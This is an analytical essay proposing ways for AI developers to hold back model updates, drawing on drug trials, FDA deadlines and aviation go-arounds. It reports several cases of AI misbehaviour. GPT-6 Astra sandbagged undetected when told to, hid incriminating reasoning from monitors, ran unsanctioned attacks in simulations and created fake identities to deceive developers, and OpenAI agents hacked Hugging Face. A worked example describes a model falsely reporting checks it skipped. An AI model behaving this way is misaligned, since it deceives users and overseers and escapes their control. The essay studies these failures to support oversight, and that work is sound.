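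Microsoft's figures don't show what happened to the third of ideas that made no measurable difference. Teams release a third of what they test if they release only changes that clearly help, and two thirds if they also release changes with flat results. A test can easily miss a small loss, and ten seemingly flat changes that each reduce use of the product by 0.2% reduce it by about 2% together. Each change also adds code that somebody has to maintain. Releasing flat changes is still tempting because the team has already done the work, and a flat result seems to remove the only reason not to use it.

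Software teams can drop an idea fairly easily because they will soon test another. Kohavi, Tang and Xu, in *Introduction and Motivation*, write that companies such as Google, Microsoft and Netflix run thousands to tens of thousands of experiments a year. Optimizely's median company runs only 34, but that is still two or three a month. Valuable ideas can also take little work, so a team may lose only a week's work when it drops one that fails. *Towards Continuous Compounding Effects* notes that the effort an idea takes is not strongly correlated with its value, and that small changes to Google's colour scheme were worth over $200 million a year.

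There is much weaker evidence that companies release too much because they promote people for launches. Former employees of Google and other large technology companies have often complained that promotion committees rewarded new products more than improvements to old ones. These anecdotes can't show how many launches would have gone differently under another system. They also seem to conflict with the same companies' test records, in which most ideas fail. One possible explanation is that companies test small changes strictly but reward large launches. A model update is a large launch made up of small changes, so it could get either treatment.

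### Why failing drug projects survive

A drug company can stop developing a drug after each phase of testing. Phase I tests its safety and dose in a small group, phase II tests for signs that it works, and phase III tests it in many more patients. At the success rates of 2011 to 2020, a drug that entered phase I had about an 8% chance of approval. Only 29% of the drugs in phase II went on to phase III.

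These rates show that companies often stop drug projects, but not that they stop them promptly. *Knowing When to Pull the Plug On Your Experimental Drug* (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2004) quoted Gary Cupit, a vice-president at Novartis, as saying that "we always cling to products a year longer than we should". The article estimated that a drug in clinical trials cost about $30,000 a day, so an extra year would waste about $11 million. Cupit's remark is anecdotal, though he was in a good position to know.

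A drug company can try a "quick-kill" strategy, which moves the decision to end a project to an earlier stage so that fewer drugs fail late. In *Why is it hard to terminate failing projects in pharmaceutical R&D?*, Peck, Lendrem and colleagues (2015) argued that targets work against this strategy by encouraging "progression-seeking" behaviour. For example, a research unit with a target of moving ten drugs into the next phase will tend to find ten, whether or not ten deserve to advance.

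Peck and colleagues suggested that companies calculate what else they could do with the money, so that ending a project looks like a gain instead of a loss. They also wanted companies to explain the approach to staff and shareholders, and thought communication with financial markets was particularly important, presumably because investors may otherwise see a cancelled drug as bad news. The article is a two-page commentary, and its proposals are informed but untested.

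They also proposed letting staff learn how their early decisions turned out. But staff who stop developing a drug that would have worked rarely find out, just as a developer rarely learns that it held back a good update. If a rival develops a drug that works the same way, its results partly show whether stopping was right, but this can take ten years.

### AstraZeneca's reform

AstraZeneca is the best-known company to have changed how it makes these decisions and published the results. Between 2005 and 2010 it brought more drugs into late-stage development than the industry average, but they failed at a higher rate, according to BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018). We would expect this if staff were trying to move drugs forward instead of finding out whether the drugs worked, but it doesn't prove that this was their aim.

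AstraZeneca reviewed its projects from those years and identified the five factors that mattered most for success. *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014) lists them as the right target, patient, tissue, safety and commercial potential. The target is the part of the body's chemistry that the drug acts on, and the "right tissue" means that the drug reaches where it needs to work. The company adopted this "5R" framework in 2011. It also tried to build a culture of "truth seeking", in which staff would want to know early if a drug was going to fail.

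AstraZeneca calculated that its success rate from choosing a candidate drug to the end of phase III rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016.

The improvement is large, but a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of it the reform caused. Senchaudhuri notes in *Maximizing Preclinical Knowledge for Optimal R&D* that the company had been below the industry average in every phase except the first, so its results would probably have improved somewhat anyway. BioCentury pointed out that the data covered well-established targets and conventional types of drug, and that newer biology would be a harder test. Few drugs chosen in 2012 could have finished phase III by 2016, so the 19% probably combines the success rates of different drugs at different stages.

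A higher success rate also doesn't necessarily mean more medicines. Suppose a company picks 100 candidate drugs and four succeed, a rate of 4%. If it learns to reject 79 of the failures, four out of 21 succeed, and the rate is 19%. The company saves a lot of money, but patients get the same four medicines. If the company becomes too strict and picks only 16, of which three succeed, the rate is still 19%, but patients have lost a medicine. An AI developer that judged itself by the share of its releases that went well would have the same problem.

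### Deadlines at the drug regulator

Deadlines may also affect decisions. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports that a 1997 US law gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ten months to review a standard application for a new drug and six months for a priority one. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard professor, and two colleagues studied whether such deadlines made approved drugs less safe.

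A study published in 2008 originally reported that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were later withdrawn or given serious safety warnings at up to five times the rate of drugs it approved sooner or after missing the deadline. *News Briefs* lists several well-known examples, including the painkiller Vioxx, which left the market in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

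The pattern is only partly due to drugs with more problems taking longer to review and so ending up close to the deadline. The drugs that missed the deadline took even longer, yet in the original figures they had fewer safety problems later.

The FDA challenged the data. It said its approval dates differed from Carpenter's and that it couldn't reproduce the study's numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Douglas Throckmorton, an FDA official, added that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, which would leave few other drugs to compare them with. Janet Woodcock, the agency's drug evaluation director, dismissed the idea that deadlines affected safety and said the FDA wouldn't approve a drug if it wasn't ready, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

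Carpenter then published a correction. He admitted mistakes the FDA had pointed out, but said the agency's records also contained errors and his conclusions still held. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the new figures. The 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 had a 15% chance of a later severe safety problem, which is about 13 drugs. With so few, the underlying rate could be from about 9% to 24%, so any comparison with other drugs is imprecise.

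There is less doubt that deadlines affect when the FDA decides. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues found in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012) that decisions pile up before deadlines, and Throckmorton had said much the same while criticising the earlier study. Some evidence suggests that this rush makes the decisions worse, but that is still disputed.

The FDA can meet a deadline by rejecting a drug or asking for more data. An AI developer's launch date usually leaves less room for this, because it is a date for releasing the model rather than deciding whether to. Missing it therefore looks like a failure, even if the developer was right to hold the model back.

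Slow reviews harm patients too, which is the main argument for having deadlines. Suppose 100 new drugs would each prevent 300 deaths a year. Reviewing them all for two more months would lead to 5,000 more deaths. If the extra time revealed five dangerous drugs that would each have killed 500 people, it would save 2,500 lives, so the delay would do more harm than good. If each would have killed 2,000 people, the delay would be worthwhile. Carpenter's study can't show which case is closer to the truth, because it counts only the harm from drugs that the FDA approved.

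### Aviation: a rule that crews seldom follow

On a stable approach, an aircraft descends toward the runway at the right speed, angle and rate, with its wheels and flaps in position for landing. Airlines set a height, often 1,000 or 500 feet, by which the approach must be stable. If it isn't, or if it becomes unstable later, the crew must go around, which means climbing away and trying again. CAAF's *Stabilized Approach Criteria and Prevention of Unstabilized Approaches* (2026), a circular from Fiji's aviation regulator, requires the crew to do this immediately. It also bars airlines from taking action against pilots who go around for safety reasons and follow the proper procedures.

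Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a report to the Flight Safety Foundation, found that 3.5% to 4% of approaches are unstable and that crews continue 95% to 97% of these to landing. A million flights would therefore include at least 35,000 unstable approaches but only about 1,000 to 2,000 go-arounds in response. Smith (2018), in *Go Around Decision-Making & Execution Project*, reported the same statistics from individual studies of more than ten airlines.

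Pilots are more likely to abandon a landing when the approach is worse, but they still land from most of the worst approaches. *Improving Pilot Go-Around Decision Making and Outcomes* (2024), from the US aviation safety group CAST, found that crews went around from fewer than 5% of unstable approaches in general and from 18% of those it classed as egregious.

Crews have continued unstable approaches for decades, and the problem may be getting worse. In August 2026, the UK CAA warned in *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (2026) that crews were continuing more of them. The CAA estimated that continuing makes an adverse event, such as a hard landing or a tail strike, 80 to 100 times more likely, according to AIN's *Aircraft Go-arounds Are a Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026). That is presumably relative to stable approaches, but a crew whose approach is already unstable needs to compare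 the risk of landing now with the risk of going around.

### Why crews keep going

Fear of punishment doesn't seem to be the main reason pilots land from unstable approaches instead of going around. Blajev and Curtis describe a survey of 2,340 pilots, each of whom recalled either a go-around or an unstable approach that ended in a landing. Depending on the group, 3% to 7% of pilots said their company reprimanded people for going around, while 43% to 50% said it reprimanded people for continuing. Pilots also rated company pressure as one of the weakest influences on their decision.

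Pilots who went around and pilots who landed differed most in how dangerous the approach had seemed to them. On a scale from 1 to 6 for how risky and unmanageable the situation was, those who went around gave an average rating of 4.2, compared with 2.4 for those who landed. Crews who went around were also more likely to have been prompted to do so. Someone had prompted the crew in 56% of the go-arounds, compared with 13% of the landings.

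Not all of these differences show that the pilots who landed had poor judgment. The go-arounds more often involved wind shear or poor visibility, so some of those approaches really were more dangerous. The pilots were also recalling events from two or three years earlier, on average, and they already knew how the approaches had turned out.

Most of the pilots who continued reported a normal landing, yet many regretted the decision. Their agreement that they shouldn't have made their decision averaged about 4.1 on the same scale, compared with 1.4 for pilots who went around. This regret may have done little to affect their next landing. The British regulator called the practice of continuing "insidious" because crews and airlines can mistake an uneventful landing for evidence that the approach was safe enough, which is an example of outcome bias.

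Managers often didn't know how widely crews ignored the rule. In a second survey, of 128 airline managers, 45% said they knew their company's compliance rate. Those who gave a figure put it at 34% on average, about ten times the industry rate. Few of the managers who opened the survey finished it, and Blajev and Curtis suspected that those who did were more concerned about the problem than most.

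### When the rule asks for too much

Crews may also ignore the rule because they think it is too strict, and they may be partly right. Most policies require a go-around if a single measurement is outside its limit. Pilots in the survey thought they could still correct their speed or rate of descent until about 500 feet. An approach to a long, dry runway that is slightly too fast at 900 feet isn't very dangerous.

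Going around is also risky. Pilots rarely do it, so they get little practice, and they report that one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome. If crews always followed the rule, a million flights would produce at least 35,000 go-arounds from unstable approaches. At the one-in-ten rate, 3,500 of them could be hazardous, compared with 100 to 200 now. More practice would probably reduce the danger, but full compliance with the present rule might not make flying safer.

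The potential benefit is also large, though estimates vary. Blajev and Curtis report that going around could have prevented 83% of runway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the runway, and conclude that it could prevent 54% of all accidents. But only about a third of accidents are runway excursions, so preventing 83% of those would cut accidents by about 27%. Smith applies the 83% to all accidents during approach and landing, which would give the 54%.

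According to Smith, airlines want crews to follow the policy but don't want a go-around for every unstable approach, and they can't have both. If a rule requires people to stop far more often than anyone wants, they learn to treat it as optional, even when it matters. A rule against releasing any model update with a regression would probably have the same effect.

### What no-fault policies have achieved

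Under a no-fault policy, an airline promises not to punish pilots for going around. Airlines have combined these policies with other changes, so there is little evidence of what the policies do on their own. Few pilots report being reprimanded for going around, so removing that threat alone probably can't change much.

The Canadian airline Porter introduced a no-fault policy along with new procedures and closer monitoring. Before the change, the pilot who wasn't flying had only one call to make at 500 feet, "go around". Silence could mean that the approach was stable, or that the pilot hadn't noticed a problem or didn't want to challenge the captain. Under the new procedure, that pilot has to say at both 500 and 100 feet either that the approach is stable or what is wrong with it.

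Gronlund, in *Reporting and Analyzing Data Equals Positive Safety Outcomes*, reports that Porter's overall go-around rate more than doubled after the changes, from 0.75 to 1.73 per 1,000 flights. However, there was no control group, and some of these go-arounds may have had nothing to do with unstable approaches. The new rate is also low in absolute terms. If Porter had as many unstable approaches as the industry average, its crews would have gone around on at most 5% of them. Porter wanted more go-arounds, but it also hoped that earlier warnings would help crews correct the approach and avoid unnecessary ones.

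Air Canada changed its rule on when crews must go around. According to its *Stabilized Approach, Landing and Go-Around (SALGA)*, crews still aim to be stable by 500 feet, but a separate hard limit now applies at 200 feet. A crew that is slightly off at 400 feet therefore has time to fix the problem without breaking the rule, and crews must go around only in fewer, more serious cases.

The airline's rate of unstable approaches that ended in a landing fell from 1.10 in 2019 to 0.36, a drop of 67%, although its headline figure is 74%. Part of the drop may come from the new definition of "unstable", because an approach that settles down between 500 and 200 feet might no longer count. But the rate of aircraft flying too high above the correct descent path also fell, from 1.65 to 0.37, and the new definition can't easily explain that. The pandemic might have contributed, since the airline introduced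 the changes as the pandemic began.

The new definition accounted for nearly all of the drop in recorded long landings. Between 2021 and 2023, 153 aircraft touched down more than 3,000 feet along the runway, but only two went past the new limit. Air Canada describes this as a 99% reduction in exposure to go-arounds. The new limit may well be more sensible, since it depends on the aircraft's performance instead of on runway markings. But changing a limit can eliminate nearly all recorded violations without anyone flying differently.

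Low compliance doesn't seem inevitable. A couple of airlines told Blajev and Curtis off the record that their crews followed the policy nearly 100% of the time. Because the airlines are anonymous, outsiders can't check the figure or find out how the airlines achieved it.

### How model releases differ

Stopping is common when a project needs a good result to continue, and rare when it will continue unless someone intervenes. A software idea usually has to do well in a test before it is released, and a drug has to do well in one trial phase before it enters the next. An aircraft on approach will land unless the crew abandons the landing, which they have to decide within seconds while flying the plane.

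Developers keep an experimental adjustment to a model only if it produces good results, but once a finished candidate has a launch date, they release it unless somebody objects. This could explain how a developer can reject most of what it tries and still release nearly every candidate.

There are other important differences:

| | Software test | Drug trial | Landing | Model update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
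| What one decision covers | Usually one change | One drug | One approach | Many adjustments at once |
| Wait for another chance | Days | Years | Minutes | Weeks or months |
| Who can stop it | The company | The company or a regulator | The crew | Usually only the developer |
| Main danger in stopping | Missing a small gain | Patients wait for a good drug | The go-around itself | Users keep the incumbent's faults |

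Stopping should be easier in some respects for a model developer than for a drug company or a pilot, because holding an update means a shorter wait than holding a drug and avoids the immediate physical danger of a go-around. But a software team can drop one bad change and keep the rest, whereas a model developer may have to retrain and retest the whole model to remove one. A drug company must also satisfy a regulator that gains nothing from the drug's sales, while the people who approve a model update usually work for the company that made it.

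Pilots have a stronger personal reason to stop than almost anyone at an AI company, because they are on the plane. They still continue at least 95% of unstable approaches to landing. If a release team doesn't think a particular update is dangerous, making the team bear more of the harm from a bad update might therefore achieve less than incentive theory predicts.

Airlines know, or could find out, how often their crews break the rule, because flight data record the speed, height and descent rate of every approach, and analysts can compare these with limits the airline set in advance. If the airline had told its pilots only to use good judgment, nobody could calculate a compliance rate, and each landing that broke the rule would look like a reasonable decision. An AI developer that hasn't written down what would stop a release has the same problem.

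## Decision structures that could make a no-op normal

Most large developers already have someone who can stop a release. But that person has to argue against releasing a finished model that has a launch date and usually some good test results. The eight structures below make that argument easier to win, or require the people who want to release the model to justify it. No experiment seems to have tested any of them on model releases, so the evidence comes from other fields and from a few decisions at AI companies.

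### Writing the criteria before the results

Before anyone evaluates the candidate model, the team writes down what the model must achieve to replace the current one, such as a 2-point lead in user preference on a fresh test. The team dates the document and gives a copy to an outsider. If the candidate falls short, the current model stays, and nobody has to make a case for keeping it.

A launch that would have gone ahead unless someone intervened now needs a good result first, as most software ideas do. The team also can't wait until afterwards to choose its measure of success. Choosing it later, like repeated retesting, would give a useless candidate several chances to pass by luck.

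OpenAI has a rule like this for severe risks. Its *Preparedness Framework* committed it to pausing development of a model that reached the "Critical" threshold until it had worked out further safeguards. In August 2026 it decided that GPT-6 Astra presented a Critical cybersecurity risk and paused some training for two weeks, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). This is good evidence that a written threshold can bind a developer, although OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face the month before, which was reason enough to pause on its own. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published similar criteria for ordinary updates.

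A team can get around the structure by setting the criteria very low or by writing them after seeing early results. A company can also change the criteria later. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules in August because they were out of date. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model. Either may be sensible, since old rules stop fitting new models. A simple protection is to apply any change only from the next candidate onward.

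### Regressions that block a release

A developer may not want to accept certain serious faults in exchange for a higher average score. It can choose a few measures, such as how often the model misreports its own actions or gives bad answers to people in crisis, and set a margin for each. A candidate that gets worse on any of them by more than the margin doesn't ship, however good it is at everything else. Someone worried about such a regression then doesn't have to prove that it outweighs the average gain.

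The list has to be short to limit false alarms. Five tests, each with a 1% false alarm rate, would stop only about 5% of harmless updates.

The wording of the rule also matters. If it forbids statistically significant regressions, a team can pass by running a small test, because small tests rarely find anything significant. It's better to make the team show that any regression is smaller than the margin. Suppose both models misreport their actions in 2% of tasks and the margin is 1 percentage point. The team would need to test each model on about 1,500 tasks to rule out a larger difference with 95% confidence. That is feasible. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

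OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite another regression reported in the same overview: the model was harder to monitor than Sol. It was less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and when testers told it to underperform on purpose, it could do so without being detected. OpenAI noted that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall.

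That may have been a good trade. But OpenAI has since proposed shared safety checks for all developers and wants the first to focus on how well people can monitor a model, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). If OpenAI had put that measure on a blocking list in September with a tight margin, GPT-6 Astra would probably have failed.

The company does something closer to this structure with jailbreaks, retesting new models against the ones that worked in earlier rounds.

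The most obvious way to cheat is to leave a measure off the list because the candidate might do badly on it. A team can also replace a test with a new one, so that nobody can compare the candidate's score with the incumbent's, or train the candidate on questions that resemble the test. If the developer runs both the old and new tests for at least one release, it can compare the two models on each.

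### Letting testers object

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI committed to treating "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B test results were good. It also said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. These commitments should give expert doubts more weight against good scores, but they set no threshold for how much doubt should block a launch.

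A developer could answer this by giving five experienced testers both versions, without saying which is which, and asking which they would rather give to users. Each tester writes down an answer before seeing any scores or talking to the others. Suppose a tester prefers the incumbent to 20% of good updates and to 60% of bad ones, and the testers judge independently:

| Objections needed for a hold | Good updates held | Bad updates held |
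|---|---|---|
| One of five | 67% | 99% |
| Two of five | 26% | 91% |
| Three of five | 6% | 68% |

If one objection were enough, the team would hold most of its good updates and would soon stop listening to the testers. Requiring two might be right if a hold means a few days of investigation, and three if it means dropping the candidate. A developer can replace the invented 20% and 60% with real figures by keeping the testers' answers and checking them later.

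The evidence for this structure comes mostly from the GPT-4o update. OpenAI's decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra relied on two evaluations, so we can't infer from it whether the company would now stop a launch because of testers' impressions alone.

A team that wanted to neutralise the testers could choose agreeable ones or give them the model the day before launch. The group could also become agreeable without anyone planning it, if people who object too often stop getting invitations. Volunteers who sign up early are no substitute for invited testers, since they are probably the users most eager for something new.

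### A decision-maker outside the team

People who commission a project tend to stick with it, so a developer can have someone else decide whether to ship the update. The team presents its evidence and answers questions, then leaves before the decision is made. A manager from another department doesn't share the team's credit for a launch, but still works for a company that wants the revenue. A board committee is a little further removed from that incentive, and a regulator gains nothing from sales.

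Under the process OpenAI published in November 2026, a model moves from research in an isolated environment to staff use and then to release. Before each move, a safety review covers the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or forgo a release if the evidence is insufficient, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The company's Safety Advisory Group can check these decisions, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Under the April 2025 rules, though, OpenAI's leadership made the final decision, and it also had to worry about revenue.

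OpenAI has also brought in outsiders to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which all study how AI models behave. Having assessors inside a company makes problems harder to overlook, but it doesn't in itself give the assessors a veto.

Outside testers can find things that a company's own tests miss. GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target in OpenAI's test for that behaviour. But 25 days after the release, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the model had carried out unsanctioned attacks in its simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), it created fake identities to deceive software developers, among other things. Both results can be right,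 because the tests were different and the model often seemed to know it was in a simulation. Still, anyone who relied only on OpenAI's scores would have thought the model better behaved than it was.

Jackson concludes that a private company shouldn't make these decisions, even though OpenAI seems to have made a good one about GPT-6.1 Astra. An official would have different incentives and would probably be too cautious, because people would blame the official for a harmful model but rarely hear about a good one that arrived late. A company could also weaken any outside decision-maker by sending the evidence late or in enormous quantities.

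### Signing for an override

Sometimes a senior person will want to release a candidate despite an objection, and will be right. Under this structure, the objector writes a sentence or two. Whoever wants to release the candidate writes and signs a full reply, including what result would prove them wrong, and posts it where colleagues can read it. A month later, somebody else compares the reply with what happened.

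This moves most of the work from the objector to the person who wants to release. That person also can't later say that everyone made the decision. The best evidence for it is the antibiotics trial, in which written justification seemed to work mainly while it was required.

OpenAI is moving toward more written justification. In September 2026 it said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in the aviation and nuclear industries, a goal that *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls an "aspirational north star". But the people who write a safety case usually want the project to continue, so they will naturally look for evidence that it can. Printing the best objection on the first page would help offset this bias.

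OpenAI already lets any employee propose publicly disclosing a safety incident, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements, according to 日本時事新聞. Letting any employee put an objection to a release on record would be a fairly small step.

Signed reasons can turn into boilerplate within a few months, though a form with three fixed questions would limit this. Lawyers may also advise people to write as little as possible, because a court could one day read what they write. If every objection starts a public argument with a vice-president, people may stop objecting. Letting staff object anonymously would reduce this problem, though in a small team everybody would probably guess who had objected.

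### Holds with an owner and a date

A team that holds back a candidate model can name the hold, put one person in charge of it, set a review date, and write down which results would reopen the release. If the candidate hasn't produced those results by the review date, the current model stays in place. A plan like this gives people something definite to do, and having that is probably part of why active surveillance became acceptable in prostate cancer.

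OpenAI did something similar in the summer of 2026 with a model trained for very long tasks. During limited use by staff, the model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests hadn't covered, and the company paused access. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), it restored limited access only after it had built tests from those failures, improved the model's alignment, begun monitoring whole sequences of actions and given users more control. The company doesn't seem to have set the conditions in advance, but the pause led to work on the actual problem.

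Anthropic announced two less complete holds in November. It postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to at least January, to improve security and alignment. It also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, which detect harmful requests, improve. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes both as voluntary steps that Anthropic calls experiments. The first has an earliest date but no published test for ending it. The second has a condition, but "improve" is vague. A numerical threshold for the classifiers would make it much harder to end the pause just because of a competitor's launch.

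The main danger is that the review date becomes the new launch date without anyone deciding that it should. There is also the opposite risk that the owner changes jobs and nobody ever reopens a good candidate.

### Credit for a sound hold

A bonus for every decision not to ship would also reward teams that had failed to build a good candidate, so managers should reward the quality of the decision instead. A reviewer who doesn't know what the team decided reads the criteria and test results and says which version users should have had. If the reviewer chooses the existing version and the team kept it, the team gets as much credit as for a justified launch.

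Scoring forecasts would also help. Each person involved writes down the probability that the candidate is better. Once the answer is known, their penalty is the square of the error. Someone who said 60% loses 0.16 if the candidate was better and 0.36 if it was worse. On average, people do best by writing what they believe. For this to work, the company also has to learn whether the candidates it held back were better. When a candidate isn't dangerous, the company could finish the comparison with volunteers.

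Little evidence supports this structure. Proposals that drug companies treat a cancelled project as a gain are untested, and airlines' no-fault policies remove a punishment that few pilots reported facing anyway.

The company as a whole may get some credit, but that does little for the engineers who lost their launch. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, tells recruits to let the companies they turned down know which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that other companies then "become much more interested" in the practice. This claim flatters Anthropic, but it is plausible because AI researchers are scarce and many care about safety.

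If the company gave teams credit for every hold, they could propose hopeless candidates just to hold them. Credit therefore has to depend on the reviewer's answer.

### Publishing the numbers

Every quarter, a developer could publish how many candidate updates it had, how many it released, held and rolled back, and how often someone overrode an objection. No developer is known to do this. The report could give the reasons in broad categories without naming any model, so rivals would learn little. Staff would see that holding an update is a normal result, and outsiders would have more evidence than the few holds that become news.

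A single year's figures would be weak evidence about any one company. Suppose every developer puts forward 20 candidates a year and holds 15% of them on average. By chance, one company might report no holds in a year and another might report six. After two years, though, it would be hard to explain no holds among 40 candidates as luck, because the chance of that is about one in 700.

A company could still make itself look careful by counting every rough version it discards, so the figures need a fixed definition of a candidate. A reasonable definition would be any version that staff have scheduled for release or tried on users.

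### Waiting periods and legal duties

The law currently affects how developers describe their release decisions more than how they make them. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, but leaves much of the content of the release process to them. Its heaviest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, according to TensorFeed.

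Those frameworks generally set absolute limits. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments by developers, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, to stop deployment if dangerous capabilities appear before the right safeguards are ready. A developer can meet that standard with a model that is worse than its predecessor. Because new laws increasingly rely on these frameworks to hold companies to account, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed 12 of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

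The EU's AI Act sets duties for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and since August 2026 the EU has been able to restrict the sale of models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets the California and EU rules, covers models it has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally. These duties are about very serious harm, so a chatbot that flatters people slightly more than the last version would probably not trigger them.

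In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November essay outlines a law under which government or licensed testers could block both releases and internal training. It would also require companies to assess a frontier model's risks when they start to train it or use it internally, which is earlier than most release reviews.

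The essay's best-known proposal is a waiting period, but it doesn't apply to public releases. A developer with a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, during which staff can still use the model for safety and security work. The wait slows development and leaves more time to find faults. But a company that can sell a new model before it can use it for research has, if anything, slightly more reason to launch quickly.

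Another of Amodei's proposals is closer to a release rule. It would block the training or deployment of models whose capabilities have grown without matching gains in safety. A regulator could apply it to a candidate like GPT-6.1 Astra if the model were capable enough to fall under the law. Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race. These concerns are a reason to let legislators write the thresholds, but not a strong argument against having thresholds.

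### A worked example

A fictional developer has an update for a model that answers questions and carries out tasks on customers' computers. In 20,000 side-by-side comparisons, users preferred the updated model's answer 51.5% of the time and the current model's 48.5%. In 2,000 test tasks for each model, the current model falsely reported its own actions 40 times (2%) and the updated model 80 times (4%), for example by claiming to have run a check it had skipped. A rival will launch a new model next week.

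The candidate passes the first structure because it meets the requirement the team wrote down six weeks earlier, a lead of at least 2 points. False reports are on the developer's list of blocking measures, with a margin of 1 point. To pass, the whole plausible range for the increase in false reports would have to be under 1 point. The range is about 0.9 to 3.1 points, so the candidate clearly fails.

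Two of the five testers preferred the incumbent, and both wrote that the new model sounded too sure about unfinished work. The company requires three objections to stop a release, so these two wouldn't be enough, but their comments fit the test result. They also cast doubt on the 3-point lead, because a model that reports unfinished work as finished will often look better than one that reports it accurately, especially to a user who doesn't check.

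A manager from another department makes the decision, after working out what the update would do in 100 tasks. Users would prefer the new answer in 3 more tasks than they would prefer the old one, but they would also get 2 more false reports than now. The update is therefore worth releasing only if a false report does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a slightly better answer does good. That seems very unlikely, since someone may spend hours finding out that a check never ran.

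The sales team expects a three-week hold to lose 2% of the product's revenue of $50 million a week, or $3 million. With 10 million tasks a week, releasing now would produce 600,000 extra false reports over the same period. If each wastes ten dollars' worth of a customer's time, customers lose $6 million. Because the company would bear the first loss directly but very little of the second, there is good reason to write both down.

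The manager holds the update. The head of sales could still take it to the chief executive, who would have to sign a public reply to release it, but decides not to. This is the record:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What are we deciding? | Whether users get the May candidate or keep the March model |
| Decision | Keep the March model |
| Who decided? | Head of developer tools, who had no part in building the candidate |
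| Criteria, written six weeks ago | Preference lead of at least 2 points: met. False reports no more than 1 point higher: not met |
| Evidence against holding | Users preferred the candidate by 3 points; three of five testers did too |
| Confidence that the candidate is better for users | 20% |
| Objection | Head of sales: a rival launches next week, and we may lose $3 million |
| Reply | Customers would probably lose more than that, and they keep a model that works |
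| Name and owner of the hold | "False reports, May"; head of evaluation |
| Review date | Three weeks from today |
| What would reopen the release? | 2,000 new tasks that rule out an increase of more than 1 point, and a lead still above 2 points |
| If the candidate fails again | The March model stays and the team moves to the next candidate |
| Can staff use the candidate? | Only in an isolated environment, with full monitoring |
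| Count for this quarter | One hold, for honesty |

At the end of the quarter, a reviewer reads the evidence without seeing the team's decision. If the reviewer would also have kept the March model, the team gets its credit.

Slightly different facts would change the answer. If the rate of false reports had doubled from 0.01% to 0.02%, the headline would be the same, but the increase would be only one false report in 10,000 tasks, and the developer should probably release. If false reports occurred only when the model worked on customers' computers, the team could propose and test a chat-only version. If the candidate also fixed a serious security weakness, the developer should ship that fix by itself as soon as possible.

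### Good updates and fixes will arrive late

Any rule that stops bad updates will also stop some good ones. With five blocking measures and a 1% false alarm rate on each, a developer that proposes 20 harmless updates a year would wrongly hold about one of them. If a retest takes a week, users get that update a week late. This delay seems acceptable, but a developer with noisier tests or more blocking measures would hold good updates considerably more often.

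Urgent fixes need a faster route. A change that closes a security hole could skip the preference test and the testers, and ship after passing only the blocking measures. Teams will be tempted to label other changes as urgent fixes. The developer can limit this by allowing only one change at a time on the fast route and giving the update a full review within a week or two of release.

These structures require few resources compared with existing safety work. A decision record takes an afternoon. By comparison, OpenAI said that its new training controls would add an average of 20% to the computing needed for some training, and experts estimated that it had spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate the Hugging Face hack, according to Forlini.

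### The rules will become a ritual

This is a serious objection, because it has already happened to the go-around rule in aviation.

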